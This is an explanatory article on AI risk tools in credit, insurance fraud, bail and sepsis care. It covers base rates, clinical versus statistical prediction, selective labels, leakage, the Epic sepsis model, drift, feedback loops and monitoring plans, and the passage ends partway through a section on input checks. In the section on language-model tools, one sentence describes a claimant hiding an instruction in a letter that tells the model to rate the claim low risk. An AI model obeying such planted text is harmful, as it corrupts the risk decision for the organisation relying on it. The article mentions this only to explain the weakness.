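# Human review, monitoring and retraining of AI risk tools: when they reduce error

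## What AI risk tools do and what the claim about error says

An AI risk tool is a model that turns data about a case into a score or recommendation about a possible bad outcome. A bank may use one to estimate whether a borrower will default, and a hospital may use one to spot patients who are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Courts, insurers and public agencies also use them. The term "AI" applies only loosely to some of these tools, since many are short checklists whose points come from older statistics. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, identifies only one modern machine-learning system in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

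People often say that AI risk tools reduce error only with proper training, proper monitoring and a human in the loop. Most of the terms in that claim have more than one meaning, and the evidence differs depending on which meaning is used.

### From data to decision

The model uses data about a case to produce a score, usually a probability or a number of points. The organisation sets a threshold, and the software flags cases that score above it for action. Each flag comes with a recommendation, and a person or an automatic process then makes the decision.

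- In credit, a lender's model takes an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and returns a probability of default. Above the threshold the recommendation is to decline, and an underwriter has the last word.
- In fraud control, an insurer's model compares a new claim with past ones. Flagged claims go to an investigator, and the insurer pays the rest without a further look.
- In bail, the Public Safety Assessment, an American checklist, gives a defendant points on nine factors. The judge sees the result and decides on release.
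- In hospital care, software recalculates a sepsis score as vital signs and laboratory results arrive. A high score sets off an alert, and a nurse or physician decides whether to order tests or start antibiotics.

The underwriter, investigator, judge and nurse are all reviewers. Each sees the tool's output on a case and can either accept its recommendation or override it by deciding against it.

The model supplies only the score. Where to put the threshold is, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a normative question, because it settles which mistakes the organisation would rather make. And an accurate score can still lead to a poor decision. A correct sepsis alert does nothing for a patient who is already on the right antibiotic. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made the general point about banking and medicine at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational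 Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), and added that a prediction can change the very thing it predicts. (A lender that charges risky borrowers more makes it harder for them to repay.)

### Two kinds of error in 10,000 claims

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the bad outcome occurs, is 2%. The insurer's tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones.

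| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The 980 honest claims in the top row are false alarms, or false positives. The 40 fraudulent claims that the tool did not flag are misses, or false negatives. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 160 out of 1,140, or 14%, so about six in seven flagged claims are honest.

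That is a surprisingly poor yield for a tool that catches 80% of fraud, and the base rate explains it. There are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so wrongly flagging 10% of the honest claims produces far more false alarms than hits. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, a tool with the same catch rate and false alarm rate would produce 800 hits and 900 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 47%. Even at the lower base rate, the flag is informative, because fraud is seven times as common among flagged claims as among all claims, and under half a percent of unflagged claims are fraudulent.

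The tool gets 1,020 claims wrong, while an insurer that flagged nothing would get 200 wrong. On a plain count of errors, the tool makes about five times as many, and the best tool would be one that never flags anybody. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly warn that when fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model of rearrest that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

A plain count of errors is the wrong measure here because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Compared with flagging nothing, the tool avoids 160 misses but raises 980 false alarms, so it does more good than harm if a miss is at least a little over six times as bad as a false alarm. Whether it is depends on what happens to the people wrongly flagged. A phone call does them little harm, but freezing a payment to a family whose house has burned down is much worse. Raising the threshold would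 spare some of these people but let more fraud through, and no threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores perfectly separate fraudulent cases from honest ones.

Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely predicted frequencies match observed ones. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% turn out bad. If the scores on the 1,140 flagged claims average 14%, they are about right for that group as a whole. If they average 80%, the tool still flags the same claims, but its scores greatly overstate their risk. Good calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. If 2% of all claims turn out bad, a model that scored every claim at 2% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help an investigator choose which file to open.

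### What "trained", "monitored" and "in the loop" can mean

Training can mean fitting a model to past cases or teaching its users what the score stands for and when to distrust it. An organisation can do either well and neglect the other. Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, was referring to users when she argued at the National Academies workshop that people need guidance and training to know when to override a recommendation.

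"Monitored" can also mean two things. Statistical monitoring repeatedly measures a deployed tool's inputs, outputs and results, while case review means a person looks at one file. The insurer's investigators could carefully review all 1,140 flagged claims and learn nothing about the 40 misses, because nobody opens those files. They also would not easily notice if drift (a change after release that alters a tool's performance) raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 15%, because each extra false alarm looks like any other. Statistical monitoring would detect the increase, but it would not correct the decision on any particular claim.

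A human in the loop approves or makes each decision, while a human on the loop watches a system act by itself and can step in. If the insurer's software froze payments automatically while a supervisor followed the totals on a screen, the supervisor would be on the loop, and a wrongly frozen claim would stay frozen unless the supervisor noticed it. Many real arrangements are mixed. The insurer in the example has a human in the loop for the 1,140 flagged claims and none for the other 8,860. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, advises matching the formality of oversight to a system's risk, with lighter arrangements for low-risk uses.

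### Two readings of the claim

Taken literally, "only if" means that AI does not reduce error unless it has proper training, monitoring and a human in the loop. A single tool that cut errors with nobody reviewing its cases would refute the part about humans.

In practice, people tend to rely on the converse, that AI does reduce error when those conditions are in place, because it is more reassuring. This is a claim that the conditions are sufficient. A very different finding would refute it, namely that a well-built, well-monitored tool with trained reviewers did not change the error rate.

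The word "properly" can make the sufficiency reading impossible to test. If a tool with reviewers fails and its defenders answer that the review can't have been proper, no failure can count against the claim. EDPS is surely right that the effectiveness of human oversight depends significantly on its design and implementation, but testing the sufficiency reading requires a description of good design that somebody could check before the results are in.

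### Why anyone expects a gain

The expectation is older than computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of parole in Illinois that counted how many of 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and type of offence, were favourable. Prison psychiatrists had made their own forecasts. According to figures from Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, extracted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the count was right in 76% of the cases where it predicted success, against 85% and 80% for two psychiatrists. Where it predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful and skip it. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) puts the cut-off at ten favourable factors and reports 86% and 51% for the count. On those figures the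 count matches or beats both psychiatrists on each kind of prediction, but its advantage on failures is much smaller than in Meehl's figures.

Meehl, a psychologist, found 16 to 20 such comparisons. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Grove and Meehl later acknowledged in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that the exception resulted from a statistical error and should have counted as a tie.

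They also summarised a much larger collection of 136 studies, covering medical diagnosis, bankruptcy, parole and many other subjects. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly even. "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as the one between 60% and 50% correct. In most of the studies the experts had all the formula's information and more, but they still seldom did better. Experience made little difference, and the eight studies that favoured the expert had nothing obvious in common. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

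More recently, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies with 45,673 risk judgments and also found that tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgment did. But the tools' accuracy can still be modest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six American pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 for how well they ranked people by risk, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

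Recht argues that the formula's victory follows almost from the rules of the contest. Take all the cases with identical recorded data, and let *q* be the share that turn out badly. Give each of them the forecast *p*, and penalise it by the squared distance from what happened (1 for a bad outcome, 0 otherwise). The average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best forecast is just the past frequency, provided the future resembles the past. For the insurer's flagged claims, treated as one group, a forecast of 14% earns an average penalty of 0.12 and a shrug of 50% earns 0.25. An expert who sees the same data and varies the forecast from case to case can only do worse on average.

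The argument applies only when there is a short list of possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and only average accuracy matters. It also assumes that the expert knows nothing beyond the data. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict this Friday better than a table of past Fridays. Meehl accepted this, but said we should then record how often experts are right when they announce an exception. This is a good reply because it gives us a way to measure the value of overrides.

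Most of these formulas worked with no reviewer checking their output, and Burgess's count was not fitted to data. These results count against the necessity reading as a claim about predictive accuracy. But they come mostly from research comparisons, so they provide little evidence about a tool that has been in daily use for years.

### The bail simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked what would happen if an algorithm's risk ranking determined which American defendants waited for trial in jail. Their model combined many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. In a simulation, using the ranking could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, but not both at once. "Crime" here mostly means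 failure to appear in court.

The room for improvement came from the judges' inconsistency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest.

The reliability of the figures depends on some assumptions, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. Cases reached lenient and strict judges more or less at random, so Kleinberg and colleagues used defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they had no such comparison and tried a range of guesses. Judges may also have aims besides the one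 the model predicts, such as preventing violence in particular or avoiding racial disparities. The simulated gains partly address this concern, since they held for violent crime and could coincide with smaller racial disparities.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis of the same data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about what judges want. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. In the reanalysis, letting an algorithm make the decisions where those mistakes occur improved outcomes, but the effect of letting it make every decision was ambiguous and depended on how one values release against misconduct.

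### Less error than what?

The bail simulation replaces the judge with the algorithm, so it compares the tool alone with the judge alone and does not cover judges who read a score and then override it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the effect of advice as a separate question, because a tool that beats judges by itself may not improve their decisions when they use it as advice.

One of the studies in Meehl's book shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new college students, and a two-variable formula had a smaller average error than they did. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction first still tended to do worse than the formula, so their judgment probably made the predictions slightly worse, though the statistical evidence for this was borderline. But seeing the formula's predictions helped the weaker counsellors catch up with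 the stronger ones.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale, from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. An advocate of AI with a human involved could quote either number. A bank whose loan officers have never had a tool needs to compare officers with and without it. If a bank already approves loans automatically and is considering adding officers, it needs the comparison with the tool alone.

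## How risk tools come to make errors

Some faults are already in a risk tool when an organisation starts to use it. Others develop later because the cases or the data change while the model stays the same. A careful test before release can find the existing faults but not the later ones, so a good test result is only valid for a limited time.

### Predicting the wrong outcome

To train a model, a developer needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Often nobody has recorded the outcome the organisation cares about, so the developer settles for a proxy that usually goes with it. For instance, a court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show only rearrests.

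In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The tool was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict the cost of their care.

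The researchers had scores, costs and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The tool did not use race, and it predicted cost, its label, well. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

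There were sensible reasons to use cost as the label. The programme existed partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. But the choice of label greatly affected the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The researchers trained three new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14% of that group when the model predicted total cost, 21% when it predicted the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 27% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well.

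Doctors made the final decisions on enrolment, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

A proxy can also have the wrong timing. Many sepsis models are trained to predict an onset time set by a research definition called Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before that time. A model that predicts onset an hour or two ahead could score well on its label and still be too late to help.

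### Outcomes that nobody observed

Selective labels, which complicated the bail simulation, also distort training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of banks, which never learn whether the people they refused loans would have repaid them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where an agency sees some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the families it decided to investigate.

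A lender wants forecasts that are accurate for all applicants, but it only has the records to measure accuracy for those who received a loan. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two groups.

Suppose a lender's officers usually refuse applicants without a steady income. They approve 50 out of 1,000 such people because of something that isn't in the file, such as a parent's promise to cover the payments. Two of the 50 default. The records show a default rate of 4% for applicants without a steady income, so a model trained on them will recommend lending to the other 950, whose default rate might be 30%. Testing the model on held-back records won't reveal the problem, because those records come from the same 50 people.

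Lenders can fill in the missing outcomes with a family of methods called reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as extrapolating from accepted applicants or giving some of them more weight. In the example, this would return the same misleading 4%, since nothing in the file separates the 50 from the 950. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything relevant. This can happen when officers refuse every applicant of a certain type, because there are then no accepted ones to reweight.

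*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a proposal that uses agreement among experts. If several decision-makers consistently reject a kind of case, the developer assumes that those cases would have turned out badly. This fills in the missing outcomes, but it also copies any mistake that the experts share. A more direct solution is for a lender to approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. A bank can afford some bad loans for the sake of better data, but a court can hardly release people it considers dangerous just to collect data.

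### Cases unlike the training data

A model learns the patterns of the places its data came from. Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, built the first version of its sepsis model from the records of three health care organisations and sold it to hundreds of hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions, and more cancer patients. A plausible reason is that fever and abnormal blood counts are more common on cancer wards, so they are weaker evidence of sepsis there.

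This is a different problem from having too little data. A hospital with unusual patients could get poor predictions even from a model trained on millions of records from other hospitals.

### Information from the future

Leakage occurs when a developer trains or tests a model with information that nobody will have when making the decision. The model looks excellent in testing but does badly in use, because the information it relied on is missing. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) states that developers have long recognised leakage as a leading cause of errors in machine learning.

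*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a risk tool can be trained on information that won't be available when it is used. The researchers trained models to predict which patients would die in hospital, using only the diagnosis codes from 422,534 admissions. The models reached an AUC of about 0.97. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) The codes for brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. But hospitals finalise diagnosis codes only after the patient has left, so most of the useful ones don't exist when a doctor needs the forecast. Even a code for a scratched cornea ranked highly, perhaps because staff record minor injuries only when a patient is stable.

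The researchers then reviewed 100 highly cited models built on the same public database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 used these codes, despite warnings against this in the documentation of both databases.

Other leaks are harder to spot. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports an audit of its own model of death in intensive care. The audit found that an earlier version included each patient's total length of stay, which nobody knows until discharge. The developers removed it and replaced all their results. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a leak caused by how developers choose which part of each patient's stay to include. They may follow sepsis patients from admission to the start of sepsis, and everyone else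 from admission to discharge. Events that usually happen near the end of a stay, such as coming off a ventilator, then reveal that the patient never had sepsis.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends freezing the information that was visible at the moment of prediction. This is laborious because a timestamp in a hospital record may give the time an event happened rather than the time someone entered it.

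### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals could catch many of these faults by testing a tool on their own patients before switching it on. They often don't, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals had it before anyone published a large independent test.

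*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model flagged 843 of these, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, so only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. In 660 of the 843 sepsis stays it flagged, the patient received timely antibiotics anyway, which left 183 in which the alert might have made a difference.

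Karandeep Singh's team measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis prediction model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Singh attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news item from the University of Michigan's IHPI. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong given its definition, but he considered that definition less useful to hospitals and patients than his team's.

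Clues from treatment probably also inflated the model's measured accuracy. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) analysed 77,582 stays at the same hospital and varied the cut-off time for the scores. With every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62. When the researchers also removed scores from after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it was 0.47, no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of those orders came before the patient met the criteria. Some of the fall may reflect having less data early in a stay, but the pattern suggests that the model was largely detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. In response, Epic's spokesperson told Becker's, a health care trade publication,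 that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published positive effects on patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different type of model that each hospital can refit on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four American health systems. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the general version at three other Boston-area hospitals.

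| Evaluation | Version | Stays or visits | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 33% | 12% | 0.63 |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2, refitted locally | 227,091 | 60% | 13–26% | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 198,494 | 82% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, general | 31,951 | 62% | 14.5% | 0.86 |

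The studies used different thresholds and somewhat different definitions of sepsis, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the second version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues also ran the first version on the same patients, and at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was only 7% to 14%. The second version also depends less on clinicians having already acted. Its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis.

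Most flagged patients still don't have sepsis, and the figures per stay understate the burden of false alarms. The model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, and a nurse must handle alerts as they arrive. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the positive predictive value from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for every correct alert. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, but in this study muting them for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced later alerts that would have come just before sepsis began.

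A tool's overall AUC also depends on which patients are in the sample. In about two-thirds of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, the patient went home from the emergency department. These patients almost never had sepsis, and many were presumably easy to score as low risk. The AUC was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department.

Hospitals still have reason to test the model locally, despite the improvement. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong, Currey and colleagues had to set the threshold at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though both had refitted the model. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

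### Three kinds of drift

Even a tool that passes a good local test can go wrong later. If *x* is the data about a case and *y* is whether the bad outcome occurs, drift can affect three quantities.

- P(*x*) is the mix of cases. If the insurer from the earlier example starts selling policies in a region that often floods, it will receive more large claims for water damage. The chance of fraud in any particular claim may be the same as before, but the tool now has to score many claims of a type that was rare in its training data.
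- P(*y*) is the base rate. Fraud might halve after the police break up a ring that staged car accidents.
- P(*y*|*x*) is the chance of a bad outcome given the data. Photographs of a damaged car may once have been good evidence that a claim was honest. Now that anyone can generate a convincing picture of a dented door, they are much weaker evidence.

A fall in the base rate can make a tool not worth using, even if it remains just as accurate on cases with and without the outcome it predicts. With 200 fraudulent claims in 10,000, the insurer's tool had a positive predictive value of 14%. If only 100 are fraudulent, the same tool produces 80 hits and 990 false alarms, and its positive predictive value falls to 80 out of 1,070, or 7.5%. Investigators then open about thirteen files to find one fraud, instead of seven. The tool is now worth using only if a miss is more than twelve times as bad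 as a false alarm, up from about six times.

The scores go wrong too. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fraud in a claim are

P(*y* = 1|*x*) / P(*y* = 0|*x*) = [P(*y* = 1) / P(*y* = 0)] × [P(*x*|*y* = 1) / P(*x*|*y* = 0)]

If fraudulent claims still look the way they did, the last term stays the same, but the term before it roughly halves, from 2/98 to 1/99. The true odds for every claim therefore also fall by about half, and a model that was well calibrated now overstates every risk. The three kinds of drift overlap here, because the change in P(*y*) has also changed P(*y*|*x*). The model still ranks claims as well as before, so an insurer that checked only the AUC would not notice the problem.

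### Broken data and people who adapt

Sometimes the records change while the cases stay the same. A laboratory may switch units, or a software update may rename a field, and the model receives numbers with a different meaning. Missing values are especially risky when software replaces them with normal ones. The setup that Dutta and colleagues tested treated a blank entry for oxygen delivery as breathing room air. That is sensible as long as staff leave the field blank for patients who need no oxygen, but if the data feed broke, every patient on oxygen would look healthier. Faulty calculations can also reach reviewers, as happened at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania.

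Coding rules also change. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* gives as examples the move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international list of diagnosis codes and the new code for COVID-19 in 2020. After such a change, a model may treat a disease as absent because its code has changed.

People who want to beat a tool can cause drift on purpose. If fraudsters work out that an insurer rarely flags claims below $5,000, they will start filing claims for $4,900, and small claims will become riskier than they were in the model's training data. A fraud model's success can also make it obsolete, because fraudsters change their methods when the old ones stop working. Fraud models will therefore probably need attention more often than sepsis models, which nobody is trying to evade.

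### Feedback loops

Once a tool is in use, it helps create the records that people later use to judge it. In the fraud example, the tool missed 40 frauds. The insurer paid those claims without investigating, so its files list them as honest. The files therefore show only 160 frauds, all of which the tool caught. If the insurer retrains the model on these files, the model will learn that claims like the 40 are honest and become worse at detecting them.

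A feedback loop can also make false alarms look correct. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as a sepsis case only if clinicians have ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so the patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they point out that the rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model arrived and that all four health systems already had alerts from the old one. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing its scores to clinicians, as did Tuttle and colleagues.

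Successful treatment makes correct warnings look false. A tool might flag 100 patients, of whom 40 would die without early treatment. If doctors act on the flags and save 30, the records show 10 deaths, so warnings that were right 40% of the time appear to be right 10% of the time. A manager might conclude that the tool overestimates risk and switch it off. Retraining on these records would be worse, since the new model would learn that such patients are fairly safe and might stop flagging them, and doctors would then stop treating them early.

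A false alarm has to mean a case in which the bad outcome *would not* have occurred even without intervention, not just one in which it did not occur. Nobody can observe what would have happened. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* treats this as a causal problem, separate from leakage, and advises developers to specify that their model predicts outcomes under the care patients actually received. That is honest, but it means the predictions may stop being valid when care changes.

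### How quickly tools get worse

In the broadest measurement, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four common types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it at a later date, and divided its later error by its error at the start, repeating this for many different dates. Performance got worse over time in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

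The researchers had deliberately left out data with sudden breaks, so the models declined without a visible shock. Some got worse gradually. One neural network did well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model on the same data remained accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, which an average would not show.

These results are a warning for risk tools, but they don't show how often risk tools get worse, because all the models predicted amounts, such as tomorrow's temperature or the length of a delay, and none estimated the chance of a bad outcome. The 91% figure is also only the share of combinations that got worse, and doesn't measure how much worse they got.

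Evidence from actual risk tools is more mixed. Dutta and colleagues checked the second Epic model every week from March to August 2024 and found no drift. But the checks covered less than six months, and they measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest, not calibration, which is how closely the scores matched observed frequencies. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) used old records to simulate how hospital models would have performed over time, and found that calibration shifted for models of delirium and sepsis. The researchers suspected that this was because the labels for delirium and sepsis came from discharge codes, while those for a model of kidney injury came from laboratory values, but they did not test this thoroughly. If they are right, some of the measured drift came from changes in how diagnoses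 were coded rather than changes in the patients.

How long a risk tool stays accurate depends on the model, the data and whether anyone has a reason to get around it, so a fixed expiry date for all tools would be arbitrary.

### Tools built on large language models

The tools above mostly turn a fixed list of facts into a score. An organisation can instead give a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the full text of a case file and ask it how risky the case is. This is attractive because a file often contains relevant details that no checklist covers. All the faults described so far can still occur, along with a few new ones.

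The most basic problem is that the model can change without the organisation doing anything. Many organisations use a vendor's language model over the internet, and when the vendor updates it, the same file may get a different score. This resembles drift, but the cases, the base rate and the meaning of the data have stayed the same. The organisation's local test results then apply to a model it no longer uses. A contract can fix the version for a while, but vendors eventually retire old versions.

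A language model's score can also depend on wording. "Missed two of 24 payments" and "paid 22 of 24 instalments on time" describe the same borrower, but a language model may score them differently, whereas a scorecard with a box for missed payments would treat them identically. The score can shift with the order of the documents or the phrasing of the instructions, and if the software picks words partly at random, the same file can get two different scores. An error rate therefore applies to a particular model with particular instructions and settings, and even tidying up the instructions in effect creates a new tool. Free text also gives applicants a new way to cheat, because a claimant can hide a sentence in a letter telling the model to rate the claim as low risk.

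Testing on old cases is less trustworthy when the risk tool uses a language model, because the model's training text may include news reports or court documents that reveal how those cases ended. Vendors rarely publish everything they trained on, so the organisation may be unable to check for this problem, known as leakage.

Finally, a language model can write a fluent explanation for any score. The explanation may cite a missed payment that isn't in the file, which a reviewer can check. It is harder to notice when the explanation cites real facts that had no influence on the score. The points on a checklist are the reason for its score, but a language model's explanation is generated text that may not describe how the model produced the score. A reviewer can test the explanation by deleting the fact it relies on and running the case again several times. If the score stays the same, the explanation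 was probably wrong.

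## Monitoring a risk tool in use

An organisation needs statistical monitoring to find out whether a risk tool has become less reliable. A tool that has started to go wrong still produces a score for every case, and no single score shows the decline.

### Setting up the system

Suppose the insurer whose tool flags 1,140 of every 10,000 claims receives 10,000 claims a quarter. It first chooses a reference period, when the tool worked acceptably, to compare later figures with. A full year is better than a month because storms bring extra claims every winter, which could otherwise set off an alarm each December. The training data would make a poor reference because a model usually does better on the cases it learned from than on new ones.

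The insurer then chooses its measures and sets an alarm limit for each. Setting these limits involves the same trade-off as setting the tool's own threshold. Tight limits produce false alarms that staff learn to ignore, and loose ones let a real decline continue for months. Checking more measures also produces more false alarms. If the insurer checks 20 measures every month, and each has a 5% chance of crossing its limit by luck, it will get one false alarm a month on average.

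No single alarm limit suits every organisation. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how to monitor clinical risk models for unequal error rates between patient groups, added artificial drift to streams of data in 48 runs and tried three alarm limits. It recommends that an organisation decide in advance how often it will tolerate a false alarm, then find the limit that produces that rate on its own data from a stable period, rather than use any of the three as a default. The study also warns against judging a strict limit by the average delay before the alarm sounds, because that average leaves out runs in which the alarm never sounded and so makes the limit look faster than it is.

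Each alarm also needs a response agreed in advance and a person responsible for it who has the authority to act. Otherwise, the people who rely on the tool will be tempted to explain the alarm away. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on software for reading prostate biopsies, suggests triggers such as a rise in false negatives or a decline after a change of scanner. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says hospitals should keep the ability to suspend a system or return to its previous version. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends response procedures and clear responsibility for monitoring.

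The insurer's plan might look like this:

| Measure | How often | Alarm | Owner | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank or impossible values | Daily | Twice the usual share | Data engineer | Send affected claims to staff |
| Share of claims flagged | Monthly | Outside 10–13% | Claims manager | Find out which claims changed |
| Positive predictive value | Quarterly | Below 11% | Head of fraud | Check the base rate and threshold |
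| Calibration chart | After each closed claim | One expected false alarm in two years | Model owner | Test adjusted scores |
| Frauds among 1,000 unflagged claims | Quarterly | More than 10 | Head of fraud | Look for a common pattern |

### Checking the inputs

Input checks come first because they don't require knowing how a case turned out. The simplest ones count blank, duplicated and impossible values. If a hospital's data feed stops sending oxygen readings, a daily count of blanks should reveal the problem.

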